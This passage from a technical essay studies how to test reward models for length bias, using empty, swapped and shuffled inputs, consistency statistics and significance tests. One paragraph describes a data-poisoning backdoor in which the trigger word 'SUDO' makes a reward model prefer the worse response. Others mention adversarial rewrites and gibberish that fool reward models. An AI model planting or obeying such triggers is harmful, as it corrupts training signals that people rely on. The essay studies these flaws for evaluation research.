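A blank prompt and a swapped prompt can lead to opposite conclusions about the same reward model, and the clearest example comes from Xu and colleagues. Their reward models estimate the probability that a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. For each problem, they used these estimates to select one of a language model's solutions (best-of-n selection) and checked whether its final answer was right. They then repeated the selection with the question removed, and again with the questions shuffled among the solutions. The table shows the share of correct answers when one of eight solutions is selected, averaged over four sets of problems. The second column shows the language model's result without selection.

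| Reward model | No selection | Real question | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, 7B | 64.4% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Selecting answers with Llama3.1-8B-ORM raised the share of correct answers by 10.4 points when the model was given the real question and by 7.4 points when it was given no question. With the wrong question, the result was slightly worse than with no selection. Llama3.1-8B-PRM behaved similarly. The Skywork models had less room to help because the language model they were paired with already solved most of the problems, but the larger one also lost its whole gain when the questions were wrong.

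These reward models choose almost as well without the question, but worse with the wrong one, so they do compare the question with the solution when one is present. In another test, Xu and colleagues kept the question but replaced its numbers with random ones. This generally changed the scores more than an entirely different question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Removing the question probably has little effect because a worked solution repeats most of the problem, including its numbers. A test that only removes the question can therefore make it seem less important to the models than it is. Xu and colleagues come close to concluding that the models hardly need the question when they write that the models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent.

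Some of the loss under wrong questions could be an artefact of how the questions were assigned. Xu and colleagues do not state whether all eight solutions to a problem received the same wrong question. If they received different ones, the scores would also vary with the question, which would add noise to the selection. A drop caused by this noise would still mean that the question strongly affected the scores.

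The difference between the two controls makes sense given their inputs. A blank prompt is unlike anything in the training data, so a model's behaviour on it may be a poor guide to its behaviour in normal use. But a blank prompt doesn't contradict the response, and the model can still judge whatever is evident from the response alone. A swapped prompt is ordinary text written by a user, but it is paired with responses to a different prompt. This mismatch gives a model that uses the prompt a reason to reject both responses, so any preference that remains between them has persisted despite the mismatch.

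For this reason, the random-prompt results of Cai and colleagues are more informative than their empty-prompt results. If the models had judged the responses alone only because the prompt was missing, as the mathematics models did, their accuracy should have dropped when they were given a real but unrelated question. At least four of the six models still exceeded 60% on the random-prompt set. The comparison between the two studies is loose, because correct answers in mathematics depend much more on the question than preferences between two chat responses do. Still, it suggests that the OpenAssistant models largely ignored the prompt even when they were given one.

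## Consistency: does the same response win again?

The accuracies of the OpenAssistant models hardly fell when the prompts changed, but their choices may still have changed. If a reward model gains twenty correct choices and loses twenty others, its accuracy stays the same. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the same response higher on the original set and on a control set, which means that the margin has the same sign on both. Suppose one of two router answers wins by 0.8 under its own prompt. The pair is consistent if that answer also wins under a request for cat names, say by 0.3, and changed if it loses by 0.1.

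Consistency does not depend on the labels. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses flips both signs, so they agree or disagree as before. A researcher can therefore measure consistency on unlabelled pairs, which cost little to produce if a language model writes both responses to the same prompt.

### Why accuracy does not settle it

Write a for the accuracy on the original set, b for the accuracy on the control set and s for the share of pairs the model gets right both times. The share it gets wrong both times is then 1 − a − b + s, and

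consistency = s + (1 − a − b + s) = 1 − a − b + 2s

The two accuracies determine everything in this formula except s. The value of s is at most the smaller of a and b, and at least the larger of a + b − 1 and zero. Consistency can therefore be anywhere from |a + b − 1| to 1 − |a − b|.

This range is often very wide. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 pairs right on both sets. If they are the same 60 pairs, consistency is 100%. But if the model corrects all 40 of its mistakes on the second set and gets 40 other pairs wrong, consistency is only 20%. The range is much narrower on an easy test set. A model that is 95% accurate on both sets has a consistency of at least 90%, so a high consistency there adds little information beyond the accuracies.

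Some agreement would also arise by chance. Two judges with accuracies a and b whose choices are otherwise unrelated would agree in

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of pairs, which is 52% if both are right 60% of the time. If one of the two accuracies is 50%, the formula gives 50% whatever the other one is. So a model that judged only how well a response fits its prompt, and had to guess once the prompt was wrong, would have a consistency of about 50%, however good it was on the original set.

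### The results on OpenAssistant

Qwen2-1.5B-Base was the most accurate of the six models. Cai and colleagues report an accuracy of 63.86% with the real prompts, 64.13% with the empty prompt and a consistency of 89.40%. From the accuracies alone, the consistency could have been anything from 28.0% to 99.7%, and unrelated judges would have agreed in 53.9% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, rescales the result so that chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

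kappa = (0.894 − 0.539) / (1 − 0.539) ≈ 0.77

The percentages are easier to interpret as numbers of pairs. The total of 368 is still an inference, but the consistencies support it, since 89.40% is 329 of 368 pairs. The rest follows by subtraction:

| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | Right with empty prompt | Wrong with empty prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with real prompt | 216 | 19 | 235 |
| Wrong with real prompt | 20 | 113 | 133 |
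| Total | 236 | 132 | 368 |

Removing the prompts changed 39 choices, but the number of correct choices rose only from 235 to 236, because 20 changes corrected an error and 19 introduced one.

The model also repeated 113 of its 133 mistakes without the prompt. The cause of those mistakes must be mostly in the responses, so these pairs are a good place to look for length bias. The published breakdown by length gap doesn't cover this model, but it covers the instruct version, which also made about 133 mistakes. The rejected response was the longer one in about 108 of those (81%), compared with only 40% of all pairs.

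The other models behaved much the same. Across all six, consistency ranged from 88.32% to 92.12% with the empty prompt (43 to 29 changed choices) and from 85.24% to 90.42% with random prompts (roughly 54 to 35). The random-prompt percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 368, possibly because they average several random assignments or leave out a few pairs. Kappa was between about 0.67 and 0.84 for every model under both controls.

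Both ends of the range are lower for random prompts than for the empty prompt, so a wrong prompt seems to have changed slightly more choices than no prompt did. The mathematics reward models of Xu and colleagues were also affected more by a wrong question than by a missing one, but the effect here is far smaller.

Some of the unchanged choices are probably due to chance. Suppose the same response always wins in a share f of the pairs, and the winner on the control set is random in the rest. Half of the random winners will match the original choice, so consistency is f + (1 − f) / 2, and f is twice the consistency minus one. For Qwen2-1.5B-Base this gives 79%, or 290 pairs with a fixed winner and 78 without. This is a rough estimate, but under the same assumptions a consistency of 75% would mean that only half of the pairs have a fixed winner.

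Random prompts also allow a comparison that the empty prompt doesn't. A researcher can assign random prompts to the response pairs in two different ways and measure how often the same response wins under both. If the same response wins in 90% of pairs across two wrong prompts, and also in 90% across the right prompt and a wrong one, then the right prompt has no special influence on the model's choices. If the second figure is 75%, the right prompt does have a special influence.

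### What 368 pairs can show

With 368 pairs, an accuracy of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way. This margin doesn't apply to the difference between two accuracies on the same pairs. A pair that is easy on the original set is usually easy on the control set too, so most of the luck in drawing the test pairs affects both accuracies equally and cancels out.

McNemar's test makes use of this by looking only at the pairs where the outcome changed. If the control had no overall effect on accuracy, a change for the better would be as likely as a change for the worse. Write g for the number of pairs gained and l for the number lost. The test statistic is

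(g − l)² / (g + l)

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. For Qwen2-1.5B-Base the statistic is 1/39, or about 0.03. When there are only a few dozen changes it is better to compute the exact probability from coin tosses. With 39 changes, at least 27 would have to go the same way, which would move accuracy by 15 pairs, or about 4 points.

The paired standard error of the difference is 1.7 points for this model. It would be 3.5 points if the two accuracies came from separate sets of pairs. The 95% interval for the effect of removing the prompt runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 3.6, which rules out a large loss of accuracy but not a small one.

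The test is also a better way to judge the result for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which got nine more pairs right without the prompt. The empty prompt changed between 29 and 43 of each model's choices, so this model's split between newly right and newly wrong choices was somewhere between 19 to 10 and 26 to 17. The probability of a split at least that uneven by chance, in either direction, is between 0.14 and 0.22, which is not significant.

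McNemar's test only measures whether the changes lean one way, so a non-significant result does not show that the prompt had no effect on the choices. The test would give about the same result for 20 changes against 19 as for 150 against 149, although the model with more changes would be using the prompt far more. Consistency captures this difference, so it is useful to report it alongside the paired test.

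The number of pairs a study needs depends on how many choices change. If about 10.6% change, as here, a study needs about 330 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift in accuracy, and about 2,100 for a 2-point shift. If the two accuracies came from different sets of pairs, detecting the 2-point shift would take about 9,000 pairs in each set. These figures assume that each pair has its own prompt. If a dataset has ten pairs for each prompt, the pairs are not independent, and a researcher should compute the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts.

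Consistency also has a standard error, about 1.6 points for a value of 89.40%. The gap of 3.8 points between the least and the most consistent model on the empty-prompt set is less than twice the standard error of such a difference. It is also the widest gap among six models, so it would look large even if all six were equally consistent. These results don't justify ranking the models by consistency. Using 5,000 unlabelled pairs would be an easy way to reduce the standard error to about 0.4 points.

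### Small margins and large ones

Consistency, like accuracy, ignores the size of the margin, so it can miss a large effect of the prompt and count a small one. If a pair's margin falls from 3 to 0.05 under a control, the pair still counts as consistent, even though the preference's predicted probability under the Bradley-Terry model drops from 95% to 51%. If the margin moves from 0.05 to −0.05, the pair counts as changed, even though the probability only drops from 51% to 49%.

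Consistency can therefore be high even when the prompt strongly affects the scores. It can also be low when the prompt has only a trivial effect, if the test set is full of near-ties and small score changes flip many winners. Each OpenAssistant pair consists of the top response and the runner-up, so many pairs should be near-ties, and it is a little surprising that only about one choice in ten changed.

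Besides the average size of the margins, it helps to report the correlation between the margins on the two sets. The ordinary correlation coefficient has a drawback here, because it depends on which response comes first in the subtraction. Subtracting the shorter response's score from the longer one's gives a different correlation from subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. A version that doesn't subtract the averages avoids this. With m for the original margin and m′ for the control margin of the same pair,

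correlation = Σ m m′ / √(Σ m² × Σ m′²)

Reversing the order of the responses in a pair changes the sign of both the original margin m and the control margin m′, so every term in the sums stays the same. The slope, Σ m m′ / Σ m², also reflects the size of the control margins relative to the original ones. If the control halves every margin, consistency is 100%, the correlation is 1 and the slope is 0.5, so only the slope shows that the prompt had any influence.

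Consistency and correlation are closely related if the margins roughly follow a normal distribution centred on zero. For a correlation ρ, the share of pairs with the same sign is

consistency = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

| Correlation between margins | Expected consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 0.8 | 79.5% |
| 0.9 | 85.6% |
| 0.95 | 89.9% |

On this assumption, the consistencies of 85.24% to 92.12% correspond to correlations of about 0.89 to 0.97. In the table, consistency rises slowly at first as correlation increases, and a third of the winners still change at a correlation of 0.5.

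Many reward models run in bfloat16, a compact number format in which values between 8 and 16 come in steps of 0.0625, so responses with very close scores can tie. Counting ties separately is better than letting the software pick the first response each time, which would inflate consistency. Scoring the original set twice with different batch sizes is also useful, because it can show how often differences in rounding change the winner. If 1% of winners change with identical inputs, changes of about that size on a control set can't be attributed to the control.

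### Agreement with the length rule

High consistency means that the prompt rarely decided the winner, but it doesn't show what did. The length rule is 100% consistent on both prompt controls, but so is a judge that counts exclamation marks or one that prefers the response with fewer spelling mistakes. Cai and colleagues attribute the unchanged preferences to factors in the responses, not to length in particular, and then examine the plots of reward against length.

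Another useful measure is the share of pairs in which the model picks the longer response, computed separately on each set. Like consistency, it needs no labels. Suppose a model has a consistency of 90%, and picks the longer response in 60% of pairs with the real prompts and 70% with random ones. Only 10% of its choices changed, so every change must have been from the shorter response to the longer, which means the real prompts had been reducing the model's preference for length. If the share had stayed at 60%, half of the changes would have gone each way, and the real prompts would have had no overall effect on that preference.

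On the original set, the breakdown by length gap puts this share at about 84% for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, 82% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 75% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The same counts show that some of the models' prompt-independent preferences were for the shorter response. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the shorter response in about 93 pairs, and removing the prompts changed at most 43 choices in any of the six models. Even if all 43 changes had fallen among those 93 pairs, the model would still have picked the shorter response both with and without the prompt in about 50. By the same reasoning, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which picked the shorter response in only about 60 pairs, must have picked it both times in at least 17.

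For Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, we can estimate how consistent its choices would be if only a tendency to pick longer responses carried over when the prompt was removed. Suppose the model picks the longer response in 84% of pairs both with and without the prompt. If its choices were otherwise independent, they would match in 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of pairs. The model picks the longer response more often when the length gap is wide, but allowing for that raises the figure only to about 74%. Its actual consistency was at least 88.32%, so something else must have carried over too.

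Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined. The value of 0.77 for Qwen2-1.5B-Base assumes chance agreement of 54%, the rate for unrelated judges with the same accuracy as the model. Judges who share a habit of picking the longer response in 84% of pairs would agree by chance in 73% of pairs, which gives a kappa of about 0.6 for the same consistency of 89.40%. Both values are valid, so a report should state which definition of chance it uses.

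The "something else" could still be length in another form. In the reward models of Zhao and colleagues, the score rose with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell. A model that used only length, but with such a fall, could score a 120-token response above a 400-token one under every prompt. Its choices would be perfectly consistent and still contradict the length rule. So a stable choice of the shorter response rules out the length rule as the full explanation, but not a more complicated dependence on length.

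### When high consistency is good

In another kind of test, high consistency is desirable. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed RewardBench inputs in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, for example by paraphrasing the texts, adding typos, putting spaces around punctuation marks or wrapping everything in quotation marks. They require the same response to win before and after the change, which is the definition of consistency used here. They call this robustness and distinguish it from sensitivity, which is how a model reacts when the meaning does change. The empty-prompt and random-prompt sets test sensitivity, so a model passes by changing its choices.

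Wu and colleagues check which response wins because few changes leave the scores exactly comparable. Putting quotation marks around a response arguably makes it worse, so a lower score would be fair, but if both responses get them, the winner should stay the same. Their main measure, however, is the drop in accuracy, which only narrows consistency to the range between the limits derived above. The table gives these limits for a reward model they trained in the standard way, assuming both accuracies refer to the same pairs.

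| RewardBench category | Original accuracy | Accuracy after changes | Possible consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 71.9% to 84.7% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 24.7% to 83.5% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 59.9% to 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 52.5% to 79.3% |

In Chat, the drop in accuracy is a fair guide to how many choices were reversed, because the model made few mistakes at first and so had few to correct. In Chat Hard, the drop is about the same size, but anywhere from a sixth to three quarters of the choices could have been reversed.

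The upper limits for Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning are also lower than the consistency of any OpenAssistant model. Rewording the Chat pairs changed at least 15% of this model's choices, while removing the prompt changed at most 12% of any OpenAssistant model's choices. The models and data differ, and Wu and colleagues altered the responses as well as the prompts, sometimes in deliberately misleading ways. Still, if the models' choices depended on the question and not the phrasing, one would expect removing the prompt to change more choices than rewording.

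One of the changes exposed a shortcut much like length. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, every chosen solution puts its final answer in a box, and every rejected one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one top reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so at least 22% of its winners changed. The model's preference for a format showed up as low consistency because the swap changed the format and kept the content. The prompt controls remove the question but keep the length of each response, so a preference for length shows up as high consistency.

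Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. This roughly halved the drop in Chat and Chat Hard, to 7.9 and 8.7 points, and reduced it in the other categories. It also lowered accuracy on the original inputs by 2 to 6 points.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a stricter criterion. A reward model is unstable on a pair it got right if any change that preserves the meaning and the human preference makes the wrong response win. The researchers searched for such changes, for instance by having GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite the words that most affected the score until the winner changed. This criterion measures the worst case, while consistency measures how a model does on one fixed change. A model could have a consistency of 95% under ordinary paraphrases even if almost every pair has some paraphrase that makes the wrong response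 win.

Another of their tests gives a reason not to treat low consistency on a control set as proof that a model understands the prompt. They studied reward models with a backdoor, which an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. Adding the word "SUDO" to the prompt makes such a model prefer the worse response. If the prompts in a test set contained "SUDO", removing the prompts would change many of the model's choices, and the model would look very attentive to its prompts.

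Robustness tests can miss a reward model that ignores the prompt. One *reWordBench* test changes only the prompt, replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet and explaining this cipher to the model. A model that deciphers the prompt should keep its choices, but a model that ignores the prompt will keep them too. High consistency under a reworded prompt is therefore a good sign only if the same model changes its choices when the prompt asks for something else, ideally something that should reverse them.

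Running the paraphrased-prompt and swapped-prompt tests on the same pairs also gives a better baseline than 100% consistency. Suppose that paraphrasing the prompts changes 8% of a model's choices and swapping in unrelated prompts changes 11%, with the responses unchanged in both tests. Most of the 11% may then be ordinary instability in close decisions, and the prompt's meaning would account for only about three percentage points. If the figures are instead 1% and 11%, the model does respond to the prompt's meaning, though in a small share of pairs.

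## Shuffling the tokens of the responses

The prompt controls don't change the responses, so a preference that survives them could come from anything in the text, such as its length, word choice, fluency or a correct fact. A shuffled-token set narrows this down by putting the tokens of each response in random order. For example, "Hold the button for ten seconds" might become "ten the seconds Hold for button". Shuffling keeps the length and the words but removes the grammar and most of the meaning.

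Some meaning survives shuffling, because a reader can still tell that the jumble is about a button, not cats. Several features that reward models tend to overvalue also survive. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* measures some of them by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-type markers, and by calculating the share of a response's tokens that also occur in the prompt. None of these measures depends much on order, so shuffling leaves them almost unchanged.

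Cai and colleagues describe only the two prompt controls in their 2025 paper, and the abstract and poster of the ICLR 2026 version don't mention shuffled responses either. Nobody seems to have published a test of a reward model on responses with shuffled tokens. The control is therefore a design without results so far, though a few related experiments suggest what to expect from it. (The question shuffling of Xu and colleagues is a different test, because it moves whole questions between solutions and leaves the solutions intact.)

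### How to shuffle a response

The researcher encodes each response separately, shuffles its tokens, and puts them back in the chat template after the original prompt. The template's markers stay in place, and so does the end token, where many reward models compute their score. According to Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, one Hugging Face model class reads the score at the first end token that counts as part of the input. If the shuffle moved the end token into the middle of a response, such a model would score only the text before it. Interconnects also describes a reward model whose software cut off the end of long inputs without adding the end token back, so those inputs ended with the wrong token.

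Decoding the shuffled tokens into text and encoding the text again can change the response's length. If " to" lands before "day", the tokeniser will probably read them as the single token " today", which makes the response one token shorter. Other chance pairings can make it longer. A researcher can discard shuffles that change the count by more than one or two percent, or feed the shuffled token IDs to the model directly. Feeding the IDs directly keeps the length exact, but gives the model sequences that its tokeniser would never produce. Emoji and some non-Latin characters can consist of several tokens, and a shuffle that separates those tokens leaves invalid characters in the text.

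One shuffle is not enough, since some orders happen to be more readable than others. *Out of Order* (2020), a study of word order in text classifiers, averaged over ten random shuffles, which is a reasonable number here too. As with repeated prompt swaps, averaging reduces the noise from shuffling but not the noise from a small test set. Repeated shuffles also show how often two shuffles of the same pair produce the same winner. If that happens in only 55% of pairs, the model's choices on this kind of text are mostly random.

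Very short responses can come out of a shuffle nearly in order. *CRoS* (2026), a training method that shuffles the steps of a chain of reasoning, deals with this by keeping only orders that differ enough from the original. The measure is Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs of items still in their original order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

The value is 1 for an unchanged order, −1 for a complete reversal and 0 on average for random orders. With 5 items its standard deviation is 0.41, so a random order often resembles the original. With 200 items it is only 0.05. A threshold therefore matters when shuffling sentences or steps, but makes little difference when shuffling the tokens of a normal response.

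### Both responses, or only the longer one

If the researcher shuffles the tokens of both responses, neither is fluent or gives usable advice. Any preference that persists must then rest on length or vocabulary, including punctuation and formatting marks. The researcher computes consistency as for the prompt controls, and also the share of pairs in which the longer response wins. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct picked the longer response in about 84% of the OpenAssistant pairs. If length was the reason, this share should stay well above 50% after shuffling.

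The other design shuffles only the longer response and compares it with the intact shorter one. If the reward model scores the shuffled response higher, that would be strong evidence of length bias, because users would not prefer 90 tokens of jumbled text to a 40-token answer.

A model that passes this test may still have a length bias. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for the longer response and subtracts 10 for jumbled text. It scores an intact short response 9.5 points above a shuffled longer one, so it looks unbiased. But when two readable responses are equally good, it still scores the longer one half a point higher.

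Varying the length makes the one-sided test more sensitive. The researcher pairs the same intact responses with shuffled ones of equal length, then with shuffled ones two or three times as long. Suppose the model scores the shuffled response higher in 5% of pairs at equal length and in 30% when the shuffled response is three times as long. The model still usually scores the intact response higher, but the extra length outweighs the effect of shuffling in some pairs.

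Both designs need only four scores per pair, one for each response before and after shuffling. These scores can also be used to compare a response with its own shuffled version. The two have the same length and vocabulary, so the difference in their rewards measures how much token order affects the reward. This comparison should come first, because if shuffling barely changes the rewards, consistency on the shuffled set will almost inevitably be high, and the model has a more basic problem than length bias.

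### What related tests found

The closest published test shuffles sentences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested two reward models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, that scored summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers built pairs of texts in which one was meant to be better, and counted how often each model preferred that one.

| Text meant to be better | Text meant to be worse | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
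|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Three random sentences, in their original order | The same sentences, shuffled | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| A summary | The same summary with the people's roles switched | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| The title of the post | The title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |

In the first two rows, a judge that used only length or vocabulary would get 50%, since both texts have the same sentences. Both models did better, so sentence order affected their scores, more so in the larger model. The results may understate this effect, because three sentences have only six possible orders, including the original, and three random sentences from a Reddit post may not make much sense in any order.

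The last row shows why sensitivity to order doesn't rule out length bias. Writing the title twice adds length but no information. The larger model was better at detecting shuffled sentences, but it preferred the doubled title in 41.6% of cases, against 15.4% for the smaller model. Length may not be the only reason, because a bare title is already a strange summary. Still, the shuffling test alone would not have revealed this weakness.

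Newer reward models seem to give nonsense very low scores. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used sequences of 2,048 random tokens as a baseline and compared them with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave the random tokens an average score of −3.42 and the answers +17.48. A model from the same family, built on Qwen3-8B, gave the random tokens −7.94 and the answers +8.12. Almost none of the random sequences scored higher than the GPT-5 answer, although 2,048 tokens is long for a chat response. These two models therefore do not simply give longer responses higher scores.

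Random tokens are a harsher test than shuffled responses because they come from the whole vocabulary, including fragments of code and many languages, and have nothing to do with the prompt. A shuffled response still contains relevant words, so it could score higher. But if its score were close to that of random tokens, an intact short response would beat it by many points, and we would learn almost nothing about length bias in these models by shuffling only the longer response. Shuffling both responses would be more useful.

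The same baseline gives a rough estimate of the noise. Zhang and colleagues scored eight random sequences for each prompt, and for the Llama model the lowest score averaged −4.16 and the highest −2.33. That spread fits a standard deviation of about 0.64 between sequences of equal length. If shuffled responses vary as much, the margin between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.9 from shuffling alone, which would often hide a length effect of half a point. Averaging ten shuffles of each response reduces the margin's standard deviation to about 0.3.

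Vocabulary can affect the reward by itself. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard to score every possible one-token response to a prompt. These responses all have the same length and no internal order, yet positive words tended to score higher. This preference is partly justified, because the prompt called for a short answer with a clear positive or negative tone. A model with this preference could pick the same winner after shuffling because that response contains more positive words, and longer responses have room for more of them.

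In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) ran a similar test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model acting as a judge. KC altered good responses in five ways, including reordering sentences, and asked the model to choose between the original and the altered version. In English it chose the original 81.5% of the time, but KC reports no separate figure for reordering, so this is weak evidence about the effect of order. Another of the five changes repeated sentences at the end. The judge preferred the padded version in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). Each set of 40 comparisons used only ten responses, so even the difference between the languages is uncertain.

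### Classifiers that barely noticed

Experiments from 2020 and 2021 showed that language models trained to classify text often gave the same output when the text was jumbled.

The classifiers in *Out of Order* came from BERT and similar language models, the standard tools for such tasks at the time. The researchers took examples that the classifiers had labelled correctly, shuffled the words and had the classifiers label them again. Guessing would give 50%, so the sensitivity to word order is the share of the advantage over guessing that disappears:

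sensitivity = (100 − accuracy after shuffling) / 50

On CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical), accuracy fell from 100% to 50.69%, a sensitivity of 0.99. On RTE (judging whether one text implies another), it fell to 75.69%, a sensitivity of 0.49. The classifiers were least sensitive on SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive) and QNLI (judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). The researchers call the classifiers for every task except CoLA highly insensitive to word order. That seems too strong for RTE, where shuffling removed about half of the classifier's advantage over chance.

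QNLI is the task most like judging a response to a prompt. A sentence that answers a question usually shares words with it, and shuffling doesn't remove them. A reward model could also judge relevance by shared words, in which case its choices would stay the same when the responses are shuffled but change when the prompt is changed.

*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) shuffled the text used to pretrain language models. This did little harm as long as the models were then fine-tuned on normal text. Shuffling the fine-tuning data too lowered scores, especially on CoLA, RTE and PAWS (which tests whether two similar sentences mean the same thing). So the models had learned to use word order from the fine-tuning data. A reward model starts from a language model trained on an enormous amount of normal text, but its preference pairs determine what the score depends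 on. If length and a few pleasant words predict most labels, training does little to make the score depend on word order.

*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) later qualified these results by training simple linear models to work out a word's original position from a language model's internal representation of it. With 2,000 or more training examples, the linear models did this well, even for language models trained on shuffled text, provided those language models had position encodings (signals that mark where each token stands). A model can therefore hold information about word order that its output doesn't use. If a reward model's choices stayed the same after shuffling, they wouldn't depend on word order, but the model might still be able to detect it.

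BERT classifiers are small by current standards, and their tasks were simpler than judging a chat response. The low scores for random tokens suggest that current reward models strongly penalize nonsense. It is unknown whether they also strongly penalize a response whose tokens have been shuffled.

### Four invented judges

An invented example shows which explanations each control can separate. Imagine four judges, each of which uses only one kind of evidence:

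- The length judge picks the longer response.
- The vocabulary judge gives points for words it likes, such as "recommend" and "happy", and picks the response with more points.
- The fluency judge picks the better-written response and never reads the prompt.
- The prompt reader picks the response that better answers the prompt, and has to understand the response to do so.

When a control removes the evidence that a judge uses, the judge chooses at random and matches its original choice half the time. The table gives the expected consistency. The last column adds a control that replaces every word of both responses with neutral filler without changing their lengths.

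| Invented judge | Empty prompt | Random prompt | Shuffled tokens | Neutral filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length judge | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vocabulary judge | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Fluency judge | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Prompt reader | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The empty-prompt and random-prompt controls only distinguish reward models that use the prompt from those that don't. Shuffling the response tokens also identifies models that reward fluency, but distinguishing models that reward length from those that reward vocabulary requires replacing the words with filler.

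The filler has to be neutral for the model under test, which is hard to ensure. If the vocabulary judge gives even a tenth of a point for each filler word, 90 copies score higher than 40 and the judge looks like a length judge. A model might also penalize repetition and give the longer string a lower score. It helps to try several fillers and to draw the words from a list of dull ones instead of repeating a single word.

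A real reward model uses a mixture of evidence. In another invented example, length decides 60% of pairs, vocabulary 10%, fluency 20% and the prompt 10%. Consistency is then 95% with an empty prompt, 85% with shuffled tokens and 80% with filler. Doubling each figure and subtracting 100% gives the share of pairs with a fixed winner, which is 90%, 70% and 60%. The drop from 100% to 90% is the share decided by the prompt, the drop to 70% is the share decided by fluency, and the drop to 60% is the share decided by vocabulary. Length decides the remaining 60%.

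This calculation overstates the effect of length if length and other features favour the same response. When the longer response is also more fluent, the reward model may have originally preferred it for its fluency, and may prefer it for its length only after shuffling removes that fluency. The pair still counts as consistent.

### Shuffled text as unfamiliar input

The main objection to the control is that shuffled text is very different from anything in the training data. A reward model is trained on pairs of readable responses, and nothing in that training determines how it should rank two shuffled responses. Its rankings of shuffled text may therefore have little to do with how it ranks normal responses.

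Shuffling the tokens can hide a length bias. Suppose a reward model adds a little to the score for every readable sentence and subtracts a little for every error. It gives a higher score to the longer of two normal responses, but to the shorter of two shuffled ones, because a longer jumble contains more errors. Its consistency could fall well below 50%, and a researcher who read low consistency as a good sign would wrongly conclude that the model has no length bias.

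The test can also overstate length bias. A model might score normal responses by their content and fall back on length only when there is no content to score. It would then prefer the longer shuffled response nearly every time, and if the better response is usually the longer one, its consistency would also be high. Comparing the margins before and after shuffling helps detect this. If the longer response wins by 3 points on the original set and by 0.1 after shuffling, length explains at most a small part of the original margin, unless the model gives all very bad texts similar scores.

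A researcher can keep the text closer to normal by shuffling whole sentences, chunks of two or three words, or the words within each sentence. In *Out of Order*, accuracy on RTE was 75.69% with single words shuffled, 81.89% with chunks of two and 85.18% with chunks of three, so even short intact phrases preserved much of what the classifiers used. Moving whole words also avoids most re-encoding problems, because the tokens inside each word stay together.

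The drawback of shuffling sentences is that more of the meaning survives. The reordered response still contains every fact, and a good judge should often choose it again, so persistence under sentence shuffling is no evidence of length bias. The shuffled version may not even be worse. Reordering the steps for resetting a router ruins the answer, but reordering a list of cat names changes nothing, and a one-sentence response can't be reordered. *CRoS* shuffles whole reasoning steps because the content of each step stays the same, which makes it easier to attribute a change in the result to the order.

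Running several levels of shuffling on the same pairs is more informative than choosing one. Suppose consistency is 92% with sentences shuffled, 88% with words shuffled inside sentences and 85% with all tokens shuffled. The model's choices then hardly depend on order at any level, and length or vocabulary becomes a plausible explanation even for normal text. If the figures are instead 92%, 88% and 52%, the model may be unable to interpret the input once all tokens are shuffled, and the 52% is weak evidence about its usual behaviour.

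Switching the roles of people in a text, as in the summarisation experiment, avoids most of the problem. "She broke my phone" becomes "I broke her phone", which is still grammatical and has nearly the same words and length. Both reward models scored the correct version higher more than 90% of the time. This test needs a text in which someone does something to someone else, so it suits stories better than instructions or code.

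A researcher can also remove the unfamiliarity of shuffled text by training a new reward model on shuffled responses and testing it on shuffled responses. Its accuracy would show how well length and vocabulary together predict a dataset's labels. On the OpenAssistant test set, an accuracy of about 60% would mean that vocabulary adds little to the length rule, and 70% would mean that the words contain many more clues to the labels. Neither result would show whether an existing reward model uses those clues.

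## Why a preference can survive a change of prompt

The shuffled-token control has no published results yet, so the evidence against the OpenAssistant reward models comes from the empty-prompt and random-prompt controls. Changing the prompt rarely changed which response the models preferred. Cai and colleagues also conclude, from plots of reward against length, that the models rely heavily on length. This conclusion needs more support, because the preferences could have stayed the same for other reasons.

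### Signal and artefact

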